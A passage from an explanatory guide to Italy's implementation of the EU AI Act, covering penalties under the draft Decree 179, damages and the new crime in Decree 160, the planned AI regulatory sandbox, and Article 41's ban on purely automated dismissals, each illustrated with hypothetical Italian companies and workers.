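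The AI Act does not expressly say that it uses the word in the same way. If the Court decided that it does, that meaning would override the Italian definition, because an EU regulation takes precedence over national law. Until then, the subsidiary's lawyers have a strong reason to rely on the Italian text. The subsidiary could not also claim the lower cap for small companies, because the EU's definition of a small business generally takes the rest of the group into account.

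### Orders and public statements for minor breaches

An authority does not have to impose a fine for a breach that caused little harm or danger. Article 22 of the draft offers two alternatives:

- The authority can order the company to end the breach and not repeat it. It can also specify what the company must do, and by when.
- If the breach is already over, the authority can publish a statement that names the company and describes what it did.

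Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot and does not tell customers they are talking to a machine. ACN could order the shop to add a notice within 30 days. If the shop adds it, the case ends without a fine.

If the shop ignores the order, ACN can fine it for the original breach and increase the fine by up to a third, so a €90,000 fine could become €120,000. The increased fine still can't exceed the usual ceiling, which is €150,000 for this shop. A €135,000 fine could therefore rise only to €150,000, even though a full third more would bring it to €180,000.

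An order under Article 22 replaces the fine, unlike the orders that ACN can give about a dangerous product. If ACN tells the Bologna company to withdraw its X-ray software because it misses tumours, the aim is to remove the risk, and ACN can also fine the company.

The public statement may worry some companies more than a small fine. A company that sells software to hospitals could lose customers if ACN names it, while a €5,000 fine would hardly affect it.

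### How an authority sets the amount

For larger breaches, the authority must apply the criteria in Article 99 of the AI Act. These include how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately, what it gained, and whether it cooperated or reported the problem itself. The authority must also consider the company's size and any fines already received for the same conduct. The Italian draft adds one criterion, which is whether the company broke a substantive duty or only a formal one.

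Two shops that both fail to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot could therefore be treated very differently. If one shop loses its notice for a week because of a faulty website update, and restores it as soon as a customer complains, ACN would probably issue an order or a public statement at most. If the other removes its notice for a year because it finds that customers buy more when they think they are talking to a person, it could expect a fine in the upper part of the range, because it acted deliberately and made money from it.

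The criterion on earlier fines matters because one act can break several laws. If the second shop's chatbot also collected personal data illegally, the Garante could fine the shop under data protection law. ACN would then have to take that fine into account when setting its own.

### Procedure and appeals

Every authority must first tell the company what it is accused of, and must give reasons for its decision. Beyond that, the authorities follow different procedures.

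| Authority | Where the draft places the procedure |
|---|---|
| AgID | A regulation that AgID adopts itself |
| ACN | The regulation on ACN's fines under the 2021 decree-law that set up the agency |
| Bank of Italy | Article 145 of the banking code |
| CONSOB | Article 195 of the code on financial intermediation |
| IVASS | Articles 311-septies and 324-octies of the insurance code |
| Garante | No specific procedure, which is why the Garante asked for a reference to its own |

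Law 689 fills any gaps, as long as it is compatible with the authority's own procedure. Under that law, an authority normally has 90 days from establishing a breach to notify a company in Italy, or 360 days to notify one abroad. The company then has 30 days to submit a defence and ask for a hearing. The right to collect a fine expires after five years.

The draft excludes one part of Law 689, the option to settle early. Under Article 16 of that law, an offender can usually close a case within 60 days by paying a third of the maximum fine, or twice the minimum if the law sets one and this is cheaper. Without the exclusion, the €2 billion software company could have paid €20 million to end the case before ACN made a decision, however serious the breach. A small offender would gain little from the option, because its fine would often be below a third of the maximum.

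The articles on penalties do not create a new court or a special appeal, so existing rules apply. A bank can contest a fine from the Bank of Italy in the Court of Appeal in Rome. Under Law 689, a company in Italy fined by ACN or AgID would ordinarily have 30 days to challenge the fine in a civil court. Administrative courts hear challenges to orders to withdraw a product, so a company that objects to both a fine and a withdrawal may need two sets of proceedings over the same software.

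### Publication

The authority must publish an extract of its decision on its website without delay. If the company appeals, the authority adds a note about the appeal and, later, its result.

The authority must leave out the names if publishing personal data would be disproportionate to the breach, if publication could create a cybersecurity risk or damage a criminal investigation, or if it would cause those involved disproportionate harm, provided that harm can be determined. The supplier of a water utility's control system might cite the cybersecurity risk, because a published account of the system's weak point could help an attacker.

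A company that commits a serious breach could therefore pay a large fine and remain anonymous, while one that commits a minor breach is named in a public statement under Article 22. The authority can avoid this by issuing an order or a small fine for the minor breach instead, but an order does little once the breach has ended.

ACN also reports the fines to the Commission each year, as Article 99 of the AI Act requires. The other authorities must therefore tell ACN about the fines they impose and any court cases.

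### Fining public bodies

The AI Act lets each country decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The draft's articles on penalties say nothing about this.

There is a good argument that ACN could fine INPS, the welfare institute, if nobody there properly oversaw the system that selects disability claims for checks. Article 21 of the draft allows fines against everyone whom Article 99 of the AI Act covers, including deployers, and the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file states that a deployer can be a public authority. Italy has fined public bodies before. In 2021, the Garante fined INPS €300,000 under data protection law.

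INPS could reply that the AI Act requires each country to have a specific rule on public bodies and that Italy did not write one. Law 689 permits fines only where a law provides for them, so any doubt would count in favour of INPS. Its argument seems the weaker of the two, because Article 21 provides for fines on deployers and makes no exception for public ones. A court might have to decide.

If Italy's national cybersecurity agency (ACN) can fine the social security institute (INPS), the basic ceiling is €1 million, because a public institute has no turnover in the ordinary sense. An order to correct the system would help the claimants more than a fine, which would move public money from one agency to another.

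### What the authorities can fine now

Article 23 of the draft ties each fine to particular articles of the AI Act, so the authorities cannot fine a company for breaching a duty that does not apply yet. Postponing the high-risk duties therefore also postpones the fines for breaching them, even though the articles on penalties set no separate dates.

As a second protection, Law 689 lets an authority impose a fine only under a law that was in force before the breach. Decree 179 took effect on 23 October 2026, so ACN cannot use it to fine a company that used a banned system in 2025 and stopped in September 2026. If the company had still been using the system in November, ACN could fine it for that use.

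| Conduct | Earliest date for a fine under Decree 179 |
|---|---|
| Practices banned since February 2025, such as reading employees' emotions | 23 October 2026 |
| Hiding from users that they are talking to a chatbot, or not labelling a deepfake | 23 October 2026 |
| Offering AI systems for making sexual deepfakes without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Not marking synthetic content from systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
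| Breaching the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Breaching the duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (Tremolada, 2026) reports that on 2 December the EU banned AI systems used to create child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and that the transition period for marking synthetic content ended. Since Article 23 of the Italian draft refers to Article 5 of the AI Act as a whole, the highest Italian fines should also apply to violations of the new ban.

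Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) stress that this transition period did not postpone the transparency rules in general. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system stayed in place, as did the duties on deepfakes and on AI-generated texts that inform the public about matters of public interest. A local news site can already be fined for publishing such a text without a label, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

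The 7% of turnover that small businesses most often hear about, and that the summary of Fabi's guide also mentions, is the maximum fine only for breaking the bans. A shop with a turnover of €2 million that doesn't tell customers they are talking to a chatbot would face an Italian maximum of 1.5%, or €30,000.

### Where the money goes

Under Article 25 of the draft, ACN and AgID receive the money from their own fines through the state budget and must use it first for their work on AI. AgID receives the full amount, after a decree from the economy minister. Money from fines imposed by the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS is allocated under each sector's existing rules. Article 25 does not mention the Garante.

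The case for this arrangement is that the decree provides no new funds elsewhere. If ACN has to investigate more companies, those that broke the law, rather than taxpayers, help pay for the work. The priority for AI also makes it harder for ACN to spend the money on its larger task, national cybersecurity.

The objection is that ACN benefits from the fines it imposes. Suppose it finds that the €2 billion software company has broken a provider's duty, and the breach is on the border between minor and serious. A fine of even a tenth of the maximum would bring ACN €6 million, while an order would bring it nothing. This could affect ACN's decisions even if everyone there acts in good faith, because an agency short of specialists may come to see fines as a normal part of its budget. The danger is greatest in borderline cases, where Article 22 gives ACN the most freedom to choose.

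There are some safeguards. ACN has to give reasons for its decision, publish it and defend it in court, and it may have to repay the fine if it loses. No official personally receives a share. The Garante already keeps some of its fine revenue, but only half. The same limit for ACN would have reduced the incentive to fine, and so would sending the money to the general budget and funding the agency directly. Direct funding would have required money that the government had decided not to spend.

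None of the money goes to people whom the system harmed. They have to claim compensation separately, and Decree 160 helps them do so.

### Claiming damages under Decree 160

Under the ordinary rules, the patient whose lung tumour the Bologna company's software missed would normally have to prove three things to get compensation from the company: that it did something wrong, that the patient suffered harm, and that the wrongdoing caused the harm. Causation is especially hard to prove with AI, because even an expert may be unable to say whether better testing would have led the software to recognise one particular tumour.

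NT+ Diritto lists four protections in Decree 160:

- The injured person can get access to the system's technical documentation.
- The law presumes a causal link between the breach and the harm.
- The injured person can sue in a court close to home.
- The injured person can claim directly against the company's insurer.

In 2029, the patient might ask for the technical documentation, which shows that the company never tested its update on this type of tumour, although the AI Act required suitable tests. Medical records show that the cancer spread during the months before the diagnosis. The court can then presume that the missing tests caused the delay, unless the company shows that they did not.

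The company might do this with the hospital's logs. If the logs show that the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the warning, the missing tests made no difference. The patient would then have to claim against the hospital.

The presumption covers only the link between a breach and the harm, so the patient must still prove that both occurred. It does not help if the software met every requirement and still missed the tumour. A breach unrelated to the harm should not be enough either. If the company's only mistake was a missing CE marking, it could easily show that the marking had no effect on the diagnosis.

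The European Commission proposed a similar presumption for the whole EU in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would also have required the injured person to show that the fault had probably influenced the system's output. Italian courts will have to decide how strong the connection between fault and output must be under Decree 160. If they require a lot of technical evidence of that connection, the presumption will help injured people less than it seems to, and access to the documentation will matter more.

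Patients may also be able to rely on the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was at fault. The directive also has its own rules on access to evidence and on presumptions. A claim under the directive could be the easier route if the company followed the AI Act but its X-ray software was still unsafe.

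If ACN has already fined the company for not testing its update, the patient can use the published decision as evidence of the breach in either claim.

### The new crime in Article 437-bis

Decree 160 also adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code. According to *Italian firms face ad bans over AI-generated content offences* (Rijo, 2026), the provision punishes failing to adopt the required technical security measures or human oversight for a high-risk system, and altering such a system. Either is a crime only if it creates a danger.

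| Conduct | Danger to life or to public or individual safety | Danger to the security of the State |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting security measures or human oversight | 1 to 5 years in prison | 2 to 8 years |
| Altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

A manager can be criminally liable even if nobody is hurt. Suppose that in 2028 a manager at the water utility tells staff to stop checking the AI system's alerts at night, to save on wages. One night the system detects contamination but fails to close a valve. A technician on another job happens to notice and stops the water before it reaches any homes. The manager could still face one to five years in prison, because dropping the checks put people in danger.

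A professional user commits this crime only by deliberately leaving out human oversight, so the manager's intention is essential. Article 437-bis would not apply to a tired employee who missed the alert by mistake, although other crimes could apply if someone had died or fallen ill.

The rule is stricter for those who design, train, produce or sell the system. They can also commit the crime through gross negligence, though not ordinary carelessness, and the sentence is then reduced by between a sixth and a third. If the utility's supplier had recklessly left out a basic protection against a stuck valve, the supplier's engineer responsible for the omission could be prosecuted.

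Article 437-bis has been in force since 30 September 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. It punishes failure to take measures the law requires for high-risk systems, and the AI Act will not require them for stand-alone systems until December 2027. It also punishes altering such systems, but it is hard to say that someone has altered a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply.

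### When the company is liable for the crime

Under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, an Italian company can be liable for certain crimes that its managers or employees commit in its interest or for its benefit. Decree 160 adds the new crime to that list. In *Italy's AI framework*, Fragala counts this among the first national attempts to make AI governance a matter of criminal law and company organisation.

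Courts calculate these penalties in units called quotas, each worth between €258 and €1,549. According to Rijo, a company faces 600 to 1,000 quotas, or €154,800 to about €1.55 million, for a crime under Article 437-bis. For the crime of spreading harmful AI-generated content, such as a deepfake of a real person, it faces 200 to 700 quotas, or €51,600 to about €1.08 million.

A court can also suspend the company's licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising, in each case for between three months and two years. It cannot use the new provision to close the whole business. For the water utility's supplier, which sells mainly to public bodies, losing public contracts for two years could be far worse than the fine.

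A company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective system for preventing such crimes and that the offender got around it. The utility would have to show that it had a written policy requiring night checks, that it monitored whether staff followed the policy, and that the manager had concealed the change.

Under the two decrees, a more serious violation may lead to a smaller fine. In the draft of Decree 179, every rule in Article 23 that sets a fine begins "unless the act constitutes a crime". Suppose the €2 billion software company leaves out a required security measure. If nobody is in danger, ACN can fine it up to €60 million. If the omission endangers lives, it may be a crime, and the company could argue that only Decree 231 applies, with a maximum fine of about €1.55 million.

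A court could also confiscate the company's profits from the crime, and the other penalties might harm it more than the fine. Still, a company should not pay less because it put lives at risk. ACN could argue that the individual committed the crime, that the company's breach of the AI Act is a separate matter, and that the Act requires effective and dissuasive penalties. The opposing argument is that Italian law normally uses these words to prevent two punishments for the same act. If the published decree kept them, the first large case will probably depend on this question.

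## A start-up that wants to test its system: the Italian regulatory sandbox

A company that is still developing an AI system can avoid some of these fines by testing it in a regulatory sandbox, supervised by the authorities that could otherwise fine it. Suppose a start-up in Bari with nine employees is developing software for fire brigade control rooms. The software analyses emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, so that operators can decide where to send a crew first.

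Annex III lists systems that set priorities for emergency services, so the software is high-risk. The start-up will have to check the software itself, without a notified body, before selling it. Nobody on its staff has done this before.

Studio Cataldi's outline of the published decree includes regulatory sandboxes, but the details below come from Articles 26 to 31 of the June draft, which the published decree may number or word differently. The sandbox does not appear to be open yet, so the example begins in September 2027.

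### Applying for a place

AgID and ACN run the sandbox together. The Governo italiano draft divides the decisions as follows:

- The Coordination Committee sets the strategy, the priorities for testing and the order in which companies are selected.
- The heads of AgID and ACN lay down the admission criteria and the services on offer in joint decrees.
- A working group with equal numbers from both agencies examines applications, selects projects, approves the test plans and monitors the tests.

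The draft does not explain how the Committee's order of priority fits with the working group's selection. If the Committee puts health care first, the Bari start-up could wait a long time even if the working group rates its project highly. The draft does require the Committee to respect the aim of broad and equal access.

Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, have priority, as the AI Act requires. The start-up therefore goes ahead of a large software company, but must still meet the admission criteria.

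The AI Act also leaves it to the European Commission to set some common rules for all national sandboxes. Under Article 58, these rules must ensure that applicants get a decision within three months and that small companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. If the start-up applies in September 2027, it should therefore have an answer by December.

### Testing under an agreed plan

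Once the start-up is admitted, it and the authorities agree a written plan setting out what it will test, how and for how long. The authorities then explain what the AI Act requires of the software and help the company find and reduce risks. One such risk is that the software will give a lower rank to callers who speak little Italian, because it recognises fewer of their words.

The plan could have three stages:

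1. The software ranks recordings of old calls, and the company compares the results with what actually happened.
2. It runs in a real control room, but the operators do not see its ranking.
3. On a few shifts the operators see the ranking, and an experienced colleague checks every decision.

The recordings raise a data protection problem because the fire brigade made them to handle emergencies, not to develop software. Article 59 of the AI Act allows a start-up to reuse such data in a sandbox for certain purposes of substantial public interest, including public safety. This may be the most valuable thing the sandbox offers a small company without data of its own. The start-up must show that anonymous or artificial data would not work, keep the recordings in a separate, protected environment, and delete them at the end.

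The working group monitors the tests through logs, audits and a record of changes to the software. If the software sends a crew to a burning bin before a burning flat, and the company cannot reduce the risk, the authorities can suspend or end the test.

### Expertise from universities

Officials at AgID and ACN may know little about recognising speech over a bad telephone line. The Governo italiano draft lets the working group bring universities or research centres into individual projects to answer a technical question or examine a particular risk. A university can also propose its own involvement. In the Bari project, a speech laboratory could measure how often the software makes mistakes with regional accents.

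The explanatory report in the Italian Senate's file links this role to Article 45. Paragraph 8 of that article covers the universities and research centres that are to give the working group scientific support. The June text also allows the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research body, to analyse risks and run independent technical checks. AgID and ACN can involve existing test facilities and European digital innovation hubs, which help companies try out new technology.

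Neither text specifies who pays the universities for their work on a project. A laboratory might take part to get research data, but the authorities must keep companies' information confidential, which could limit what the laboratory can publish.

### What the protection from fines covers

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authorities cannot fine the start-up for breaching the Act during the project if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authorities' guidance in good faith. This protects the company from fines for honest mistakes, but it would lose the protection if it secretly skipped the second stage and showed operators an untested ranking.

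The protection adds little for most testing before a product goes on sale, because the AI Act does not apply to it. ACN could not fine the company for its work on old recordings even without the protection. The Act does cover testing in real conditions, such as the shifts in the control room, so the protection matters there.

The start-up is safe from fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance on how to comply. For the recordings, that authority is the Garante, which had no role in the sandbox under the June draft. If AgID and ACN left it out of the Bari project, the Garante could still fine the company.

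The sandbox also offers no immunity from claims for damages. Suppose that in the third stage a family's house burns down because the software ranked their call too low and the colleague missed the error. The family can sue the start-up under the ordinary liability rules, even if the company followed the plan. The start-up therefore needs insurance before it enters the control room, which may be expensive for a young company with an untested product.

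Article 57 does not mention criminal liability either. A developer who deliberately disabled a required safety measure could not rely on the article as a defence to the new crime in Decree 160. ACN also keeps its power to order corrections.

### Leaving with a report

At the end of the project, the authorities write an exit report on the tests, their results and the lessons learned. If the company asks, they also give it written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

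These documents are evidence but do not certify the software, so the start-up must still assess it, write the technical documentation and declare that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The start-up can use the test results for this and show them to ACN in a later inspection. If the Bologna company took its X-ray software through the sandbox, it could give the report to its notified body. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the documents positively into account, to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

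The report may also help with sales, because a fire brigade is likely to trust a small supplier more if two national agencies have watched its tests. The authorities can publish the report only if the company agrees, so a start-up can keep poor results from its competitors.

If the software fails in 2029, ACN may have to investigate a product whose development it supervised. The company would argue that it followed ACN's advice, and ACN might hesitate to find a fault that its own staff had missed. The draft does not require ACN to assign different staff to supervision and investigation, but the joint decrees could.

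### Defence, courts, regions and other countries

The draft provides for further sandboxes, which need regulations from the Prime Minister on a proposal from AgID and ACN:

| Sandbox | Whom the Prime Minister must consult | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with both civilian and military uses | Ministry of Defence | Drone software that finds people in rubble |
| Systems for the courts | Ministry of Justice | A tool that helps judges compare precedents |
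| Regional or local, or joint with other EU countries | The conference of the state, regions and local authorities | Software for mountain rescue in Italy and Austria |

The sandbox for the courts will need care, because the draft leaves the rules for it to the government and does not mention the Garante, which supervises high-risk systems for judges.

Article 29 lets the Italian sandbox take part in cross-border pilot projects and encourage countries to recognise each other's results. This could help the Bari start-up sell to fire brigades in France without repeating every test. The Digital Omnibus provides for an EU sandbox, run by the AI Office, for systems that only the Office supervises.

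### The existing fintech sandbox

Italy already has a sandbox for financial technology, created by a 2019 decree-law. A company can test a new financial service there for up to 18 months, with lighter regulatory requirements, supervised by the Bank of Italy, CONSOB or IVASS. A committee at the Treasury coordinates the sandbox.

The right sandbox depends on what the company wants to test. Suppose the nurse's bank in Turin wants to offer a new instant loan over the phone. It could use the fintech sandbox to test whether the service works under banking rules. If it mainly wants to know whether its scoring system treats women fairly and meets the AI Act's requirements, the AI sandbox fits better. Article 30 of the draft allows either one, and the financial authorities attend the working group's meetings when a project concerns their sector.

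A project that raises both questions might have to apply to both sandboxes and answer to two sets of supervisors. The draft leaves coordination to a Prime Minister's decree, which the financial authorities must agree to. It also gives ACN a permanent seat on the fintech committee, so at least one agency will be involved in both sandboxes.

### When the sandbox will open

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, so Italy is not late yet. As of early December 2026, the acts that the sandbox needs do not appear to be in force:

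| Subject | Who adopts it | Draft article |
|---|---|---|
| Access, management and preference for small companies | Heads of AgID and ACN jointly, coordinated by the Committee | 26 |
| Creation of the working group | Heads of AgID and ACN jointly | 28 |
| How the group works, admission criteria and services | Heads of AgID and ACN jointly | 28 |
| Defence, courts, regional and cross-border sandboxes | Prime Minister | 30 |
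| Coordination with the fintech sandbox | Prime Minister, with the financial authorities' agreement | 30 |

The draft sets no deadline for any of them. The Bari start-up needs only the first three, and the heads of AgID and ACN could put those three in a single document. Both heads also sit on the Coordination Committee, so the coordination would largely be between the two of them, and they can move quickly if they agree.

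Even if the sandbox opens on the last permitted day, it will come late for companies with high-risk systems. A start-up that applies in September 2027 and tests for nine months will leave the sandbox in autumn 2028, almost a year after the duties for stand-alone systems begin. A company that wants to sell before autumn 2028 will have to prepare without an exit report.

If Italy cannot open its own sandbox in time, it can meet its obligation by joining another country's, provided that Italian companies get equivalent access. The start-up can also ask ACN to approve a test in real conditions outside any sandbox, normally for up to six months. It would then get no exit report and no protection from fines.

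### Spain's earlier sandbox

Spain was the first member state to try a regulatory sandbox for AI. In June 2022, its government and the European Commission announced a pilot with a budget of about €4.3 million over roughly three years, paid for from EU recovery funds. They expected it to start that October. But Spain adopted the legal rules only in November 2023, opened applications in December 2024 and selected 12 high-risk systems in April 2025, almost three years after the announcement.

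The selected companies then worked through the AI Act's requirements with the authorities during 2025. Drawing partly on this work, Spain's AI supervision agency published 16 guides that December on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation.

The announced budget comes to about €360,000 per system. Adding one more project would cost less than that, because the budget also had to cover the preparation and the guides. Italy can read those guides for free and work from a finished AI Act, while Spain had to write its rules during the negotiations in Brussels. Both advantages should make the Italian sandbox cheaper and faster to set up.

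Spain's experience provides little evidence about the effect of protection from fines, because companies joined its sandbox before the high-risk duties applied and so risked few fines. Their main reason for applying was the advice, which suggests that a sandbox can attract companies even without legal protection.

### Running it without a budget

AgID and ACN get no new money for the sandbox either. The members of the working group receive no fee, attendance allowance or expenses for taking part. They presumably keep their normal salaries, but working on the Bari start-up takes time away from their other work.

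Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to ensure that their authorities devote sufficient resources to sandboxes. The Commission could therefore object if Italy opened a sandbox that admitted hardly anyone. Charging participants would not solve a shortage of funds, because the companies with priority generally take part for free.

ACN keeps the money from its fines but earns nothing from spending months advising a start-up, so it may also prefer to send its few AI experts to inspections.

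Universities and the CNR could supply some of the missing expertise, but only officials can approve a test plan or decide what the AI Act requires. Those officials have to understand the software well enough for the exit report to be useful to a notified body.

A first round of three or four projects looks possible on these terms, especially if AgID and ACN choose similar projects and reuse the Spanish guides. Running twelve at once, as in Spain, would probably need money that the decree does not provide. With only four places nationwide, the start-up in Bari would gain little from its priority over large companies, because it would mostly be competing with other start-ups.

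## A worker dismissed by an algorithm: the employment rules

The sandbox has not opened yet, but the decree's employment rules have applied since 23 October 2026. Suppose a logistics company in Piacenza uses an AI system to score its 200 warehouse workers every week on speed, errors and absences. In March 2027, the company dismisses a worker hired in 2021 after she scores below the minimum for the third week in a row. Whether the dismissal is valid depends first on what happened between the third low score and the dismissal letter.

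### What Article 41 requires

The rule is in Article 41 of the published decree. According to Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026), it contains these requirements:

- The final decision to create, change or end an employment relationship must not result solely from automated processing. This includes disciplinary sanctions and performance reviews.
- A person with effective and autonomous power must take that decision.
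- The worker's consent does not lift the ban.
- The employer must inform workers before the system starts processing their data.
- The worker can ask for an understandable explanation, obtained through a person, that covers any role AI played and the main parameters.
- A dismissal or other decision that breaks the ban is void.

Coinlabs, a finance site, warns readers that its content is AI-generated, so its account calls for some caution. But it links to the official text, and most of what it reports also appears in the June draft or in ANCE's summary of the August changes. The points on performance reviews and consent come only from Coinlabs.

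If Coinlabs is right, the final rule is in some ways stricter than the draft. The Italian government's June draft made only dismissals void and did not mention performance reviews or consent. The Garante had suggested covering evaluations that significantly affect a worker's job, and the government seems to have agreed. The labour lawyer Davide Boffi also treats sanctions based on unlawful use of AI as void in *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* (NT+ Lavoro).

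The effect varies for decisions short of dismissal. If the system suspends a worker without pay and nobody reviews the suspension, the company owes her the wages. If it gives her a poor annual appraisal that costs her a bonus, the appraisal has no effect, but she does not automatically get the bonus. The company would have to assess her again.

Much of what software does at work falls outside the rule. FAST Confsal, a transport union, welcomes the principle that an algorithm may support a decision but not take it. Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), which carries the union's view, describes software that assigns shifts, distributes workloads, reads telemetry and suggests performance ratings, often in a legal grey area. Article 41 now covers the final rating. It probably does not cover weekly shifts or daily workloads, because these do not normally change the employment relationship, whereas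 a permanent cut in hours would.

### Nobody looks at the case

In the first version of the Piacenza dismissal, the system records the third low score, writes the letter, sends it by certified email and blocks the worker's badge, all without a manager's involvement.

This dismissal is void because Article 41 concerns the decision about this worker, and no person made it. The company could argue that managers decided when they chose the minimum score and the three-week limit, but those choices set a general rule. The draft reserved the final decision to a person "in ogni caso" (in every case).

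The company would probably have broken an older rule too. Before an Italian employer can dismiss someone for misconduct, it must set out the accusation in writing and give the worker at least five days to defend herself. Courts often apply the same rule to dismissals for poor performance. A system that issues the dismissal letter directly from the score omits both the written accusation and the time to respond.

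### A manager signs without looking

In the second version, the system puts the worker on a list of twelve people to dismiss. The warehouse manager signs all twelve letters in four minutes without opening any of the workers' files.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a credit bureau, had given a bank a poor score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score but explained the method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

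The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court relied on the score's actual influence, even though the bank formally made the final decision.

On that reasoning, the manager's signature does not make the dismissal valid. The worker's lawyer would ask how often the manager had rejected the system's proposals. If the manager had signed 300 letters in two years and never refused one, the score effectively determined the outcome in each case.

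The SCHUFA judgment does not settle the matter, however. The Court was partly worried that the bank could not explain the score while SCHUFA denied having decided anything. In Piacenza, one company runs the system and signs the letter, so the worker knows whom to ask. The judgment also interprets the GDPR, while an Italian labour court would have to interpret Article 41 of the draft. The court would probably still look to the judgment for guidance, because the draft uses nearly the same words as Article 22 of the GDPR and expressly leaves that article in force.

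The worker could also rely on a second requirement in the Italian rule, which does not depend on SCHUFA. The draft gives the final decision to a person who "exercises" effective and autonomous power. A manager who signs without reading may have the power to refuse, but he has not exercised it. Coinlabs describes the published rule as requiring a person who *has* such power. If the final text uses that wording, the company could argue that the manager was free to refuse but agreed with the system.

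That argument should fail. If it succeeded, any employer could avoid the rule by paying someone to sign. Even then, the first sentence of the article would forbid a decision based only on automated processing. The second version is therefore probably void as well.

A manager who spends two minutes on each file will be harder to judge. A court could look at what information he had, whether he understood the score, whether his superiors expected him to follow it, and whether he ever departed from it. If head office makes him justify every refusal but never an approval, he has little real autonomy.

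### A manager reviews the score and gives reasons

In the third version, the manager treats the score as a reason to look into the case. He finds that one of the three bad weeks followed a minor injury, so he disregards that week. He checks the errors in the other two, sends the worker a written accusation and hears her defence. She blames faulty labels, but the labels were fine. He decides to dismiss her and explains why in the letter.

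Article 41 allows this. The worker can still ask for an explanation, and the company must then tell her that an AI system flagged her and which parameters counted most, even if a person made the decision.

The dismissal may still be unlawful for other reasons. The company must prove that it had a valid ground, and two bad weeks are unlikely to be enough. In cases of poor performance, Italian courts generally expect the worker's results to be well below those of comparable colleagues and the worker to be at fault. The company must also have collected the data lawfully. Under the Workers' Statute, Italy's 1970 law on employees' rights, many systems that can monitor staff remotely need a union agreement or a permit from the labour inspectorate.

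Even this careful manager relied on a score, so SCHUFA could apply to him if a court reads "draws strongly" broadly and he almost always agreed with the system. His best protection is to have reasons that justify the dismissal without the score, such as the documented errors and the worker's unconvincing defence.

### What "void" means for the worker

Italian law treats a void dismissal as if it had never ended the job. The court orders the company to reinstate the worker, pay her for the time in between and make up her social security contributions. This applies to employers of any size. By contrast, a worker hired since March 2015 usually gets only compensation for an ordinary unfair dismissal, and reinstatement is limited to certain cases.

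Suppose the worker earned €2,000 a month and the court rules in her favour 14 months after the dismissal. In the meantime she earned €6,000 in another job.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay since the dismissal | 14 × €2,000 | €28,000 |
| Earnings from the other job | | –€6,000 |
| Back pay | | €22,000 |
| Optional payment instead of returning | 15 × €2,000 | €30,000 |
| Total if she does not return | | €52,000 |

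The back pay is at least five months' wages, so she would get €10,000 even if she had found an equally well-paid job the day after the dismissal. She, not the company, chooses whether to go back to her job or take the 15 months' pay.

She must challenge the dismissal in writing within 60 days and normally has another 180 days to go to court. The draft sets no deadline for the company to give its explanation, so she should ask for it at once and send the challenge without waiting for the answer.

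The company can also revoke the dismissal within 15 days of receiving her challenge and pay her wages for the interval. A manager can then examine the case properly, and if there is a valid ground, the company can start a new dismissal procedure. An employer that notices its mistake early may owe only a few weeks' wages for a void dismissal.

Even a worker who had stolen goods would get her job back, at least for a while, if the system dismissed her without anyone reviewing her case. This can look excessive, but the justification is that compensation alone would let a large company treat unreviewed dismissals as a business expense. An automatic system can also repeat the same error across hundreds of workers before anyone notices.

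### Who must prove how the decision was made

The employer must prove that it had a valid reason to dismiss a worker. But a worker who claims that her dismissal is void, for example because it was retaliation, normally has to prove the facts behind that claim. The draft of Article 41 has no special rule on proof, so a company could argue that the worker must prove that nobody reviewed her case.

She could hardly do that from outside. But the draft requires the employer to *ensure* that decisions are not purely automated, and under Italian contract law, the party with a duty generally has to prove that it fulfilled it. The GDPR similarly requires anyone who processes personal data to be able to demonstrate that they follow the rules. Italian courts also consider which side has access to the evidence.

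In practice, the worker would probably first need to provide some indication that nobody had reviewed the case, such as a letter sent at three in the morning or identical texts sent to all twelve workers. The company would then have to produce the system's logs and the manager's notes and earlier decisions. Labour judges can order evidence on their own initiative and draw conclusions from a company's refusal to explain. An employer that does review a case should therefore record who reviewed it, when, and what they looked at.

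### What is new

Three earlier rules already limited automated decisions about workers.

| Rule | What it covers | What it gives the worker |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A general ban with exceptions; under the main exceptions, human intervention and a right to contest the decision |
| Legislative Decree 152 of 1997, Article 1-bis | Fully automated systems for decisions or monitoring at work | Information in advance about how the system works and what data it uses |
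| Law 132, Article 11 | AI at work in general | Principles such as transparency, dignity and non-discrimination, and a duty to inform |

The GDPR lets a company make a purely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 41 of the decree expressly rules out consent. This was already a weak basis, because data protection authorities rarely regard an employee's consent as free when refusal can have consequences.

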